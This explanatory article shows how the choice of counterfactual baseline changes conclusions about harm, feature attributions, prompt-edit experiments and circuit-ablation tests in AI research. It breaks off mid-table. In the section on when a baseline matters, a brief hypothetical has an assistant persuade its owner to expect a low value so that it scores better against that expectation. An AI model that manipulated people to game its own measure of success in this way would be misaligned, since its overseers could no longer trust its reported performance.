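# How the choice of counterfactual baseline shapes conclusions in AI alignment

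## What a counterfactual baseline is

A counterfactual baseline is the alternative situation that someone compares with what actually happened. Claims about cause, harm and improvement all need one, because each is a claim about a difference. Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, relies on many such claims, for example that a word in the input produced a model's answer or that a robot's work had a side effect. Someone has to choose the baseline for each claim, and the record of what happened seldom determines which one to use.

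Suppose an owner hands shares worth 100 to an AI assistant, and a month later the account is worth 95. The market fell in the meantime, so the shares would now be worth 80 if nobody had touched them. A competent broker would have brought the account to 97. The assistant therefore lost 5 relative to the starting value, gained 15 relative to leaving the shares alone, and lost 2 relative to the broker. All three figures are correct. Switching from the first baseline to the third changes only the size of the loss, but switching from the first to the second turns the loss into a gain. A change of baseline is a verdict reversal if it changes whether the assistant did any good, or which option ranks above which.

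Arbitrators in disputes between investors and brokers face the same choice. FINRA (2025), the body that regulates brokers in the United States, describes several measures of loss in its guide for arbitrators. For misconduct that affects a whole account, the net out-of-pocket loss is the beginning value plus deposits, minus withdrawals, minus the value on the relevant date, which is 5 here. Another measure compares the account with what a well-managed account with the same objectives would have made over the same period, which gives a loss of 2. If the competent broker had ended with only 90, there would be no loss by the well-managed measure, though the out-of-pocket loss would still be 5.

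### Kinds of baseline

Six kinds of baseline recur in alignment research.

- An earlier state is the world as it stood before the agent acted: the 100. Someone can simply look it up, and strictly speaking it is not a counterfactual. It charges the agent with everything that happened in the meantime. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object to defining harm as plain loss for this reason, since the definition cannot separate losses that an assistant caused from losses that the market caused.
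- Inaction is what would have happened had the agent done nothing: the 80.
- A default action is the single action that the agent might have taken instead. It can be inaction, but in a drug trial the natural default is often a placebo.
- A reference policy is a whole rule of conduct, such as the broker's way of trading, which includes the broker's reactions to news.
- A reference input is a stand-in for the input a model actually received, for example a black image in place of a photograph. Nobody in this comparison acts differently. Only the input changes.
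- What is normal or required is a standard drawn from habit, duty or a promise. When people blame the death of some plants on a gardener who failed to water them, the implied alternative is a gardener who did the job. Some theories of causation build in a distinction between normal and abnormal conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), though other philosophers argue against it.

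These kinds of baseline can overlap. The competent broker, for instance, is a reference policy but also fairly describes what the owner had a right to expect. Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question, so whoever asks the question must supply it. For example, "was the treatment effective?" has no answer until someone names the alternative treatment. Other researchers have proposed rules for choosing the default.

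### Computing what would have happened

The 100 and the 95 appear on the account statement, but the 80 was never observed and has to be computed, usually with a structural causal model. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model as a set of variables, a function that gives each variable's value from its direct causes and some background noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. A model of the shares needs three variables: the market's return R, the fraction A of the shares that the assistant sells before the market moves, and the final value V.

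- R = +20% or −20%, with equal probability
- A = 0 if R is positive, and 0.75 if R is negative
- V = 100 × [A + (1 − A)(1 + R)]

The middle line describes an assistant that always forecasts the market's direction correctly. The last line adds the cash from the sale to the value of the remaining shares. The market fell by 20% that month, the assistant sold three-quarters of the shares for 75, the rest dropped from 25 to 20, and the account ended at 95.

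An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Intervening to set X to x differs from observing that X equals x. Someone who observes that the assistant sold nothing can infer that the market rose and the account reached 120. But do(A=0) makes the assistant sell nothing regardless of its forecast, so the account ends at 120 or 80 with equal probability, an average of 100.

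A counterfactual also uses knowledge of what actually happened. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives the computer scientist Judea Pearl's standard three-step method.

1. Abduction: infer the noise from the facts. With 75 in cash and a final value of 95, the remaining shares are worth 20, so R must have been −20%.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in question, here with A = 0.
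3. Prediction: run the altered model with the inferred noise. The result is V = 80.

Setting A = 0.85 in the action step gives the broker's 97. If several values of the noise fit the facts, the abduction step gives a probability for each, and the answer is a probability distribution over outcomes.

The phrase "if the assistant had kept the shares" can also be read another way. This assistant keeps its shares only when its forecast is good, so if it had kept them, the market would have been about to rise and the account would have reached 120. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because it reasons from the supposed action back to its causes. The assistant lost 25 against this baseline, whereas it gained 15 against the baseline of 80. For judgements about causes, the philosopher David Lewis ruled out backtracking and kept the past fixed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's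 *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, and Pearl's recipe has the same effect. *Transporting the Past* (2026) points out that the recipe suits questions about outside manipulation but discards the mechanism that produced the action. In this example, the recipe compares the assistant with a rather different one that holds its shares into a crash it has foreseen.

Even with the past fixed, we have to decide what else may respond to the change. In a standard example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if Suzy had not. Using the same equations, the window still breaks if we remove Suzy's throw and let Billy respond, but it survives if we hold Billy to what he actually did, which was nothing. The same choice can change the result in the share example. If the owner would have sold everything herself before the fall on seeing the assistant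 sit idle, and we let her respond, the account would have ended at 100 without the assistant's sale. The sale then counts as a loss of 5 instead of a gain of 15.

### Agents, policies and returns

Much of the alignment literature uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by receiving scores. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment. The state is the situation at a given moment, an action is something the agent can do in that state, and a policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the action was in that state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected return,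 which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

In the shares example, the state is the account together with the forecast, the action is the fraction to sell, and the reward is the change in the account's value. Selling nothing is the "do nothing" action, or no-op, and a policy that always takes it is an inaction policy. Under the assistant's policy, the account ends at 120 in a rising market and 95 in a falling one, so the expected return is 7.5. Under the inaction policy, it ends at 120 or 80, so the expected return is 0. A broker who also holds in a rising market but sells 85% in a falling one has an expected return of 8.5.

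In the causal model, the assistant's policy is the equation for A. Everitt and colleagues leave the decision variable without an equation until a policy supplies one. A default-action baseline therefore replaces the equation for A with a constant, while a reference-policy baseline replaces it with another rule, which may react to the forecast.

### When a baseline can matter

Subtracting the same number from every option does not change their ranking. In the falling market, the broker ends at 97, the assistant at 95 and the untouched account at 80. Subtracting 100 from each gives scores of −3, −5 and −20, while subtracting 80 gives 17, 15 and 0. Either way, the broker ranks first, the assistant second and inaction last. Richens and colleagues use the same fact in a medical example, where the treatment with the highest expected outcome also has the largest expected improvement over no treatment.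 The number can vary with the market, as long as the agent's choice doesn't affect it. Researchers have proved several results of this kind for training reinforcement learning agents, where "baseline" is a technical term for the subtracted quantity.

An owner who only wants to pick the best option can often ignore the baseline, but one who wants to know whether they lost money needs it. The assistant's result of 95 is a loss of 5 against a baseline of 100, but a gain of 15 against a baseline of 80.

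Thresholds can also change rankings. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct a hypothetical case with three ways of handling latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They order the possible outcomes from worst to best: death, extensively drug-resistant infection, a less resistant infection, latent infection, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects.

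| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die; 5/6 keep the latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get the extensively resistant infection; 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get the less resistant infection; 1/6 recover without side effects |

We can compare the treatments by counting the patients who would do better or worse under one than under another. At least half would do better on strong antibiotics than on none, at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds would do worse on weak antibiotics than on none. These are bounds because nobody can observe the same patient under two treatments. Weak antibiotics look like an improvement when strong ones are the baseline, but when the baseline is no treatment, they look harmful and strong ones look better. The count ignores how much better or worse each patient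 does. If we instead number the outcomes from 1 to 6 and average them, all three treatments score 3.5, so they stay tied whichever baseline we subtract.

Harm measures that count losses but not gains also depend on the baseline. Richens and colleagues define harm as max{0, utility under the default action − actual utility}, averaged over what might have happened under the default, where utility measures how well off the person is. An outcome better than the default counts as zero harm, so it cannot offset a worse one elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also measures harm relative to a default decision and does not let it fall below zero.

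An owner must choose, before the market moves, whether to keep all their shares or sell them all. Keeping them yields 120 or 80 with equal probability, and selling yields 100 for certain, so the expected values are equal. If keeping is the default, selling has an expected harm of 10, because it leaves the owner 20 worse off if the market rises. If selling is the default, keeping has the same expected harm, because the market might fall. The default always has zero harm, so using harm to break the tie always favours it. Giving gains the same weight as losses would remove this effect, because selling instead of keeping also brings an expected gain of 10, which cancels the expected harm.

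Other nonlinear comparisons behave similarly. Penalties on side effects, for example, often measure the distance from the baseline in either direction. With a baseline of 100, the assistant's 95 gets a penalty of 5 and the untouched account's 80 gets a penalty of 20. With a baseline of 80, the assistant's penalty is 15 and the untouched account gets none.

The remaining case can arise even with plain subtraction. If the agent's own conduct moves the baseline, the amount subtracted is no longer the same for every option. Suppose the assistant's score is the final value minus the value the owner expected. An assistant that honestly forecasts 95 and reaches 97 scores 2. One that first persuades the owner to expect 70 and then delivers 90 scores 20. The assistant can also move the baseline without manipulating anyone. The value of an account that nobody touches "from today onward" depends on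 the trades the assistant has already made. If the comparison starts the day after the sale, the untouched account also ends the month at 95, and the assistant appears to have made no difference.

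## Explaining a model's output by comparison with a reference input

Suppose an image classifier, a model that names what a picture shows, gives a photograph of a goldfinch a high score for "goldfinch". An attribution divides that score among the pixels to show how much each one contributed. To measure one pixel's contribution, we would like to run the model on the same photograph without that pixel, but the classifier can't accept an image with a missing pixel, so another value has to replace it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) takes that value from a baseline input, which represents the pixel's absence.

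### Two ways to divide the credit

Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts at a baseline r and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, changing every feature a little at a time. A feature is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. The credit for feature i is its accumulated effect on the output f along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point r + α(x − r)] dα

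Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to feature i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The simpler method of measuring the slope only at the input x can miss a feature's effect. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the simpler method gives x no credit, even though the output is 1 there and would have been 0 at x = 0.

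Baseline Shapley, the method that Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, defend, comes from a rule in game theory for sharing a cost among several players. It switches features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, notes how much the output changes at each switch, and averages over every possible order of switching:

BSᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

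The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and n is the number of features. The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The factorial factor is the fraction of the orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Under both methods, the credits add up to f(x) − f(r), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This holds for Baseline Shapley because every order of switching starts at r and ends at x, and for Integrated Gradients by the fundamental theorem of calculus. For a given input, the baseline therefore determines the total credit to be divided. If a classifier outputs 0.9 for the photograph and 0.3 for a black baseline image, the pixels' credits add up to 0.6.

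### The product of two features

Consider the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1.

With (0, 0) as the baseline, the straight line to the input runs through the points (α, α). The slope of the product with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line and averages 1/2, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a credit of 1/2. By symmetry, x₂ also gets 1/2. Under Baseline Shapley, switching x₁ first leaves the output at 1 × 0 = 0, and switching x₂ then raises it to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the opposite order x₁ gets all the credit, so the average is again 1/2 each.

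If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, x₁ already has its actual value, so all the credit goes to x₂. With a baseline of (0, 1), it all goes to x₁.

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two methods agree on any plain product of features, whatever the baseline. For the product x₁x₂ with baseline values r₁ and r₂, both methods attribute (x₁ − r₁)(x₂ + r₂)/2 to x₁ and (x₂ − r₂)(x₁ + r₁)/2 to x₂.

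| Baseline | Output at baseline | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |

Changing only the baseline, with the model and input held fixed, can reverse the conclusion about which feature matters. Depending on the baseline, the two features are equally important, only the second matters, or only the first does. Against the baseline (2, 0), x₁ even counts against the output, because moving it from 2 to 1 lowers the product.

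Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline's own score is near zero, so that the credits divide up the output itself. All four baselines in the table pass that check, so it doesn't narrow the choice. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar objection with the function x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. But this function has only one feature, which gets all of f(x) as credit whichever zero is the baseline. The choice can change how credit is divided only when there are at least two features.

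### Dark pixels

A feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero credit. In Integrated Gradients, the factor xᵢ − rᵢ is zero, and in Baseline Shapley, switching the feature to its baseline value changes nothing. So if the baseline is a black image, no black pixel can count as important.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses a photograph of a killer whale that a classifier labels correctly. With a black baseline, the attribution leaves the black parts of the whale unmarked. A white baseline would leave white pixels unmarked instead. The paper also describes a hypothetical medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. The model predicts high risk for a patient with a reading of 0, which would be fatal, but an all-zero baseline gives blood sugar no credit for the prediction.

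Sundararajan and colleagues reasonably wanted absent features to get no credit. The approach goes wrong when the value chosen to represent absence is also information the model uses, as black is in a picture of a killer whale.

### Other fixed baselines, averages and "uninformative" inputs

Sturmfels and colleagues consider several alternatives to the black image. The valid image farthest from the photograph has no pixels that match it, but carries a good deal of information about it, as a photographic negative does. A blurred copy looks to a person as if information is missing, but blurring barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so those pixels tend to get little credit. Random noise is not biased toward any colour, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance.

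Averaging over many random baselines removes those accidents. Sundararajan and Najmi call the Shapley version Random Baseline Shapley. It draws baselines from a probability distribution, computes the credits for each one, and averages them. The averaged credits add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the distribution.

Averaging over baselines still requires the analyst to choose a population of baselines, as the product example shows. Sundararajan and Najmi suppose that the data contain (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. The average output is then 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to share, or 0.25 for each feature. If we instead draw each feature separately, so that all four combinations are equally likely, the average output falls to 0.25 and each feature gets 0.375. The ranking stays the same only because the two features are interchangeable in both distributions. If nine draws in ten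 are (1, 0) and the tenth is (0, 1), x₂ gets 0.9 and x₁ gets 0.1, and swapping the two proportions reverses the ranking.

Another option is to fill in the missing features by averaging over training examples that share the known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on a model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional average nevertheless gave credit to the other seven features, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. As with the unsold shares, observing a value differs from setting it. Observing a patient's value on an unused feature narrows the average to patients who share that value, and those patients may differ from the rest in body mass index.

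Many practitioners look for an "uninformative" baseline, one that gives the model no information on which to base a prediction. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) compared black and white images, and baselines that leave the model undecided between classes, with baselines that remove only one concept, such as the colour of a bar. They expect the best choice to depend on the application. An input that looks uninformative to people may not be uninformative to the model. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave networks images made entirely of baseline and found that, for most of the usual baselines, the networks still confidently predicted some class.

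One common way to compare baselines is to replace the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and check how fast the score falls. But the replaced pixels need new values, so the test also has a baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues ran such tests on 1,000 images and did not name a best baseline. Attributions that used training images or uniform noise as baselines generally did well, and the blurred baseline did about as well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them.

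Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, changing only the values that replaced the deleted pixels, and found that the ranking changed with those values. They also proved that the same problem arises for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature has weight 3 and value 1, and another has weight 1 and value 5. Setting them to zero changes the output by 3 and 5, so the second looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first looks more important. Integrated Gradients is among the best methods when deletion means setting features to zero, and methods that use only the slope are best when it means adding noise.

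A companion test starts from the baseline image and inserts the important pixels. Its rankings were much steadier, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the training data. They report that existing baselines that remove more information also produce stranger images, so nobody can tell whether the score fell because the information was gone or because the image was odd.

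### Altered prompts

A language model's input is a prompt, and text has no obvious counterpart to a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues set the numbers that represent each word to zero, which corresponds to no text. More recent work compares a prompt with an edited prompt that someone could have written.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that does this in bulk. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, with most prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots. A second model picks out surprising behaviour, edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, and resamples after each edit to measure how often the behaviour recurs. The researchers turn these experiments into claims that a given edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it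 moved by at most 15, and drop the cases in between. They also drop vague mechanisms, edits whose effect does not recur on a second attempt, and edits that changed several things at once. The last two filters each keep about 90% of the claims.

They then used the claims to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted which of 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, were true. It scored 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely described a causal link between them.

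One investigation closely resembles the product example. A user asked Gemma to explain a script with a function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Gemma usually described randomNum(10, 2) as returning values from 2 to 9, though the true range is 2 to 11. The investigator renamed the two parameters without changing the arithmetic.

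| Parameter names | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| max, min (original) | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

Whether the parameter names caused the error depends on which names they are compared with. Replacing them with "a, b" produces a drop of more than 80 points, so against that baseline the names plainly caused the error. With "upper, lower" the drop is 30 points, which falls in the range that the researchers leave unlabelled. These names still suggest an upper and a lower bound, so the second comparison tests the effect of the particular words but not of that suggestion.

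Which of the two names appears responsible also depends on the baseline. A comparison with "a, min" attributes the whole difference of 70 points to "max", while a comparison with "max, offset" attributes the whole difference of 80 points to "min". The error requires both names, much as the product requires both features. Applying the Baseline Shapley formula with both names neutral gives about 37 points to "max" and 47 to "min". That calculation is rough, because the neutral substitute for "min" was "offset" in one experiment and "b" in another, and with 30 responses per row a gap of ten points means little.

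Whether part of a prompt caused a model's output can also depend on whether we remove that part or reverse it. Karvonen and colleagues used posts in which people ask an internet forum whether they behaved badly, and added the user's own opinion to each. When they asked Opus 4.8 why another model had reached its verdict, its explanation cited the user's opinion every time. In half of the cases, removing the opinion had made little or no difference, so by that comparison Opus was wrong. But a model might clear the post's writer when the user gives no opinion, and otherwise agree with the user. Removing a favourable opinion would then leave the verdict unchanged, while replacing it with an unfavourable one would flip the verdict, so only the second edit would show that the opinion mattered.

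Comparisons also differ in what they let change after the edit, just as one can choose whether to let Billy throw his rock once Suzy's throw is removed. CHIVE lets the model write a new response each time. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) holds the response fixed and measures how the probabilities of each next word would differ under another prompt. It compares a prompt about an ethical dispute with the same prompt plus a suggestion that the writer is in the wrong. When the models answered freely, the suggestion lowered the accuracy of a small Gemma model from 76.2% to 72.6% and that of a DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%. A search found that at least 4 of 500 Gemma responses and at least 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses openly acknowledged the suggestion. Holding the words fixed isolates the suggestion's effect at each step,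 including shifts too small to show in a sampled answer. However, it leaves out how an early change of wording leads to later ones, which resampling includes.

### Is it enough to state the contrast?

One defence of these methods is that an attribution explains why the model gave one output rather than another. On this view, the table of products contains no contradiction, because "Why 1 rather than the output at (1, 0)?" and "Why 1 rather than the output at (0, 1)?" are different questions with different answers. Sundararajan and Najmi treat the freedom to choose a baseline as an advantage. For a model that refuses someone a loan, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on features the applicant can't change, such as age. All the credit then goes to features the applicant could change, such as not having a high school diploma.

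The defence works for the product, but stating the contrast does not always determine the answer. Take the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2, because the minimum rises only when the second feature changes, whichever feature that is. (Sundararajan and Najmi print credits of 2.5 and −1.5 for a similar case with input (5, 1), but their own formula gives 1/2 each there too.) The two methods therefore disagree about whether x₂ contributed anything, even with the same model, input and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two results somewhat subjective. We also have to specify whether the features move from the baseline to the input together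 or one at a time.

A stated contrast can also differ from the one the reader has in mind. Someone looking at a heat map for a photograph of a killer whale probably wants to know why the model answered "killer whale" rather than giving no definite answer. The calculation compares the photograph with a black image, which the model may classify quite definitely. Labelling the map "relative to black" describes the comparison accurately but doesn't answer the reader's question.

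In the loan example, if the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets zero credit however heavily the model weighs it. That suits an applicant who wants to know what to change. A regulator checking for age discrimination needs a baseline with a different age, and a report that listed zero credit for age without stating the baseline would badly mislead them.

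## Testing circuits by replacing parts of a network

Attributing an answer to inputs shows which pixels or words affected it, but not how the model used them. To find that out, researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is responsible for most of its performance on one narrow task. GPT-2 and most other language models are transformers. Their main components are attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and MLPs, small networks that process the information held at each word. Every component reads from a shared running total and adds its output to it. If we draw the model as a graph, the components are nodes, and an edge links each component to every later one that reads its output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges.

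The usual test leaves the circuit intact, replaces the activity of everything else, and checks whether the model can still do the task. The replacement is an ablation, and a circuit is faithful to the extent that it matches the full model's performance on its own. Written as an intervention, the circuit's output on a prompt x is

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã) for every activation a outside C)

where M is the full model, C is the circuit, an activation is the set of numbers that a component outputs, and ã is the replacement. As with a missing pixel, something has to fill the gap, so the tester has to choose ã, and that choice is the baseline.

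### What each replacement removes

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, review four common choices.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything the component contributed | Nothing |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of prompts | Whatever varies across those prompts | Whatever those prompts share |
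| Resample | The component's activation on one other prompt | What is particular to this prompt | What the two prompts share, plus what is particular to the other one |
| Noise | The activation after random noise has blurred the input | Detail about the words, more of it with stronger noise | Whatever survives the noise |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits each activation into its average over some reference prompts and the current prompt's deviation from that average. Suppose a component outputs 5 on the current prompt, 3 on another prompt, and 4 on average. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which removes both the average of 4 and the deviation of +1. Mean ablation sets it to 4, which removes only the deviation. Resample ablation sets it to 3, which keeps the average but changes the deviation from +1 to −1.

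Resampling can push a model toward a wrong answer as well as remove information. Miller and colleagues tested a model on recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it got about 33% right, the same as random guessing. When they resampled from prompts about athletes in a different sport, it got 0%, because the replacement activations carried information about the wrong sport.

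Zero and noise ablation can also put the network into states that it never enters in normal use. If the network then fails, the cause may be the unusual state rather than the missing information, as with strange baseline images. Mean and resample ablation usually keep the network closer to its normal states.

### The indirect object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues traced it by hand and published it in 2023. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the indirect object, "Mary". *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) describes the circuit as 26 attention heads in seven classes.

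The test prompts come from 15 sentence templates. Each uses two names in the order ABBA or BABA, where the final A is the answer. The replacement activations come from prompts that fill the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These ABC prompts don't repeat any name, so they have no right answer. Wang and colleagues averaged each component's activation over about seven ABC prompts per template, separately at each word position, and replaced all activations outside the circuit with these averages. The averages still contain information common to both kinds of prompt, including that a name should come next.

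They scored the result with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to candidate next words:

Logit difference recovered = 100% × [F(x)correct − F(x)incorrect] / [M(x)correct − M(x)incorrect]

If the full model scores the right name, "Mary", 4 points above the wrong one, "John", and the circuit alone scores it 3.48 points above, the circuit recovers 87% of the gap. Wang and colleagues obtained this figure over their prompts. A figure above 100% means that the gap is larger in the circuit alone than in the full model, and a figure below 0% means that the circuit scores the wrong name higher.

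### Changing the test

Miller and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' circuit with different versions of the original test. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. They argue that either result would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit.

The replacement value accounted for only some of this change. Resampling from the ABC prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them, but the difference was statistically clear only when the researchers replaced nodes, not edges. The score also rose steadily as they averaged over more ABC prompts.

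Scores also depended on what was replaced. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes gave substantially higher scores, because ablating a node changes the input to every later component, while ablating an edge changes the input to only one. Ablating at every word position, instead of only at the positions that the circuit specifies, gave lower scores. Miller and colleagues think the circuit's definition should settle both choices, so a circuit defined by edges and positions should be tested by ablating edges at specific positions. The indirect object circuit is defined that way, and this test, with mean ablation, gave a median score well over 100%. The test that best fits the original hypothesis is therefore one of those that would have cast doubt on it.

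Testing whole nodes instead of individual edges can also give very different results in newer models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a sequence-copying task. Keeping every outgoing edge of the chosen nodes, instead of only the chosen edges, raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The order of averaging also affected the score, though it is unrelated to ablation. Suppose the full model's margin for the right name over the wrong one is 1 point on one prompt and 5 on another, while the circuit's margins are 2 and 4. Averaging the margins first gives 3 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Taking each prompt's percentage first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores on their circuit. Some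 single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model's margin is close to zero. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the prompt scores 20,000%.

### A network whose circuit is known

Nobody knows GPT-2's true circuit, so it is hard to tell which test is right when two disagree. Miller and colleagues therefore also used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of these transformers, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

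One edge runs from the input to the network's only working attention head, which uses it only to get the position of each character. The positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling replaces this information with an identical copy and the output doesn't change. Zero ablation erases the information, and the network fails. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, even though we can read this network's program line by line.

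Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this network to test three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. They defined the correct circuit as the edges the network needs under zero ablation, but the algorithms searched by resampling or an approximation of it, and none recovered that circuit completely. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resampling and changed the algorithms so that all three scored edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, in this network and in a second compiled one.

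Mean ablation could give either answer in this example, because an average taken at each position would preserve the positional information, while an average pooled over all positions would erase it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) averages at each position, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) pools over all positions.

### How recent studies choose

Mean ablation is now common, but the average depends on which prompts are used to compute it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* averages over a separate set of arithmetic problems, so its replacement values still contain the information that the prompt is arithmetic. An average over general text would remove that information too.

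Some studies also subtract a floor from the score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the fully ablated model's score as the floor and divides the circuit's gain over it by the full model's gain, so the baseline enters the calculation twice. In the sports example, suppose the full model gets 100% of answers right and a circuit gets 60% with either baseline. The circuit's faithfulness is then 40% with mean ablation, where the floor is 33%, and 60% with resampling, where the floor is 0%.

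*Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes replacing each component's output with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss, so that researchers don't have to choose the replacement value by hand. As under mean ablation, a component whose output never varies is then assigned no importance. The method therefore suits people who want to disregard constant information, but it doesn't show whether they should disregard it.

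*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation tested often barely distinguished between groups of heads. Its claims therefore cover only what happens when a head is removed completely.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the fullest recent defence of mean ablation. Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with all other nodes set to their average value over the training data. At equal performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

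Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation against objections from Chan and colleagues, who devised a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Part of that test replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with any value the component takes on the training data. Chan and colleagues objected that averages can put a model into unnatural states, affect its performance unpredictably, and remove variation that it needs. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural states matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that they should then hurt performance much more often than help it. To guard against missing something the model needs, they also ablated only the circuits and found that performance collapsed. They concede that mean ablation is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which their circuits do not fully pass.

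They also give a reason to prefer the mean to resampling from a paired prompt. In one task, the model must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so resampling leaves the name in place. The test therefore misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, although the model needs it. In their early experiments, this kind of resampling made good scores easier to reach but produced unsatisfying circuits.

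Other researchers rerun their experiments with a second type of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani ablated each task's own circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The difference, in percentage points, measures how specific a circuit is to its task. They used zero ablation first, then repeated the work with averages over altered versions of each task's prompts.

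| Circuit made of | Search method | Specificity, zero ablation | Specificity, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
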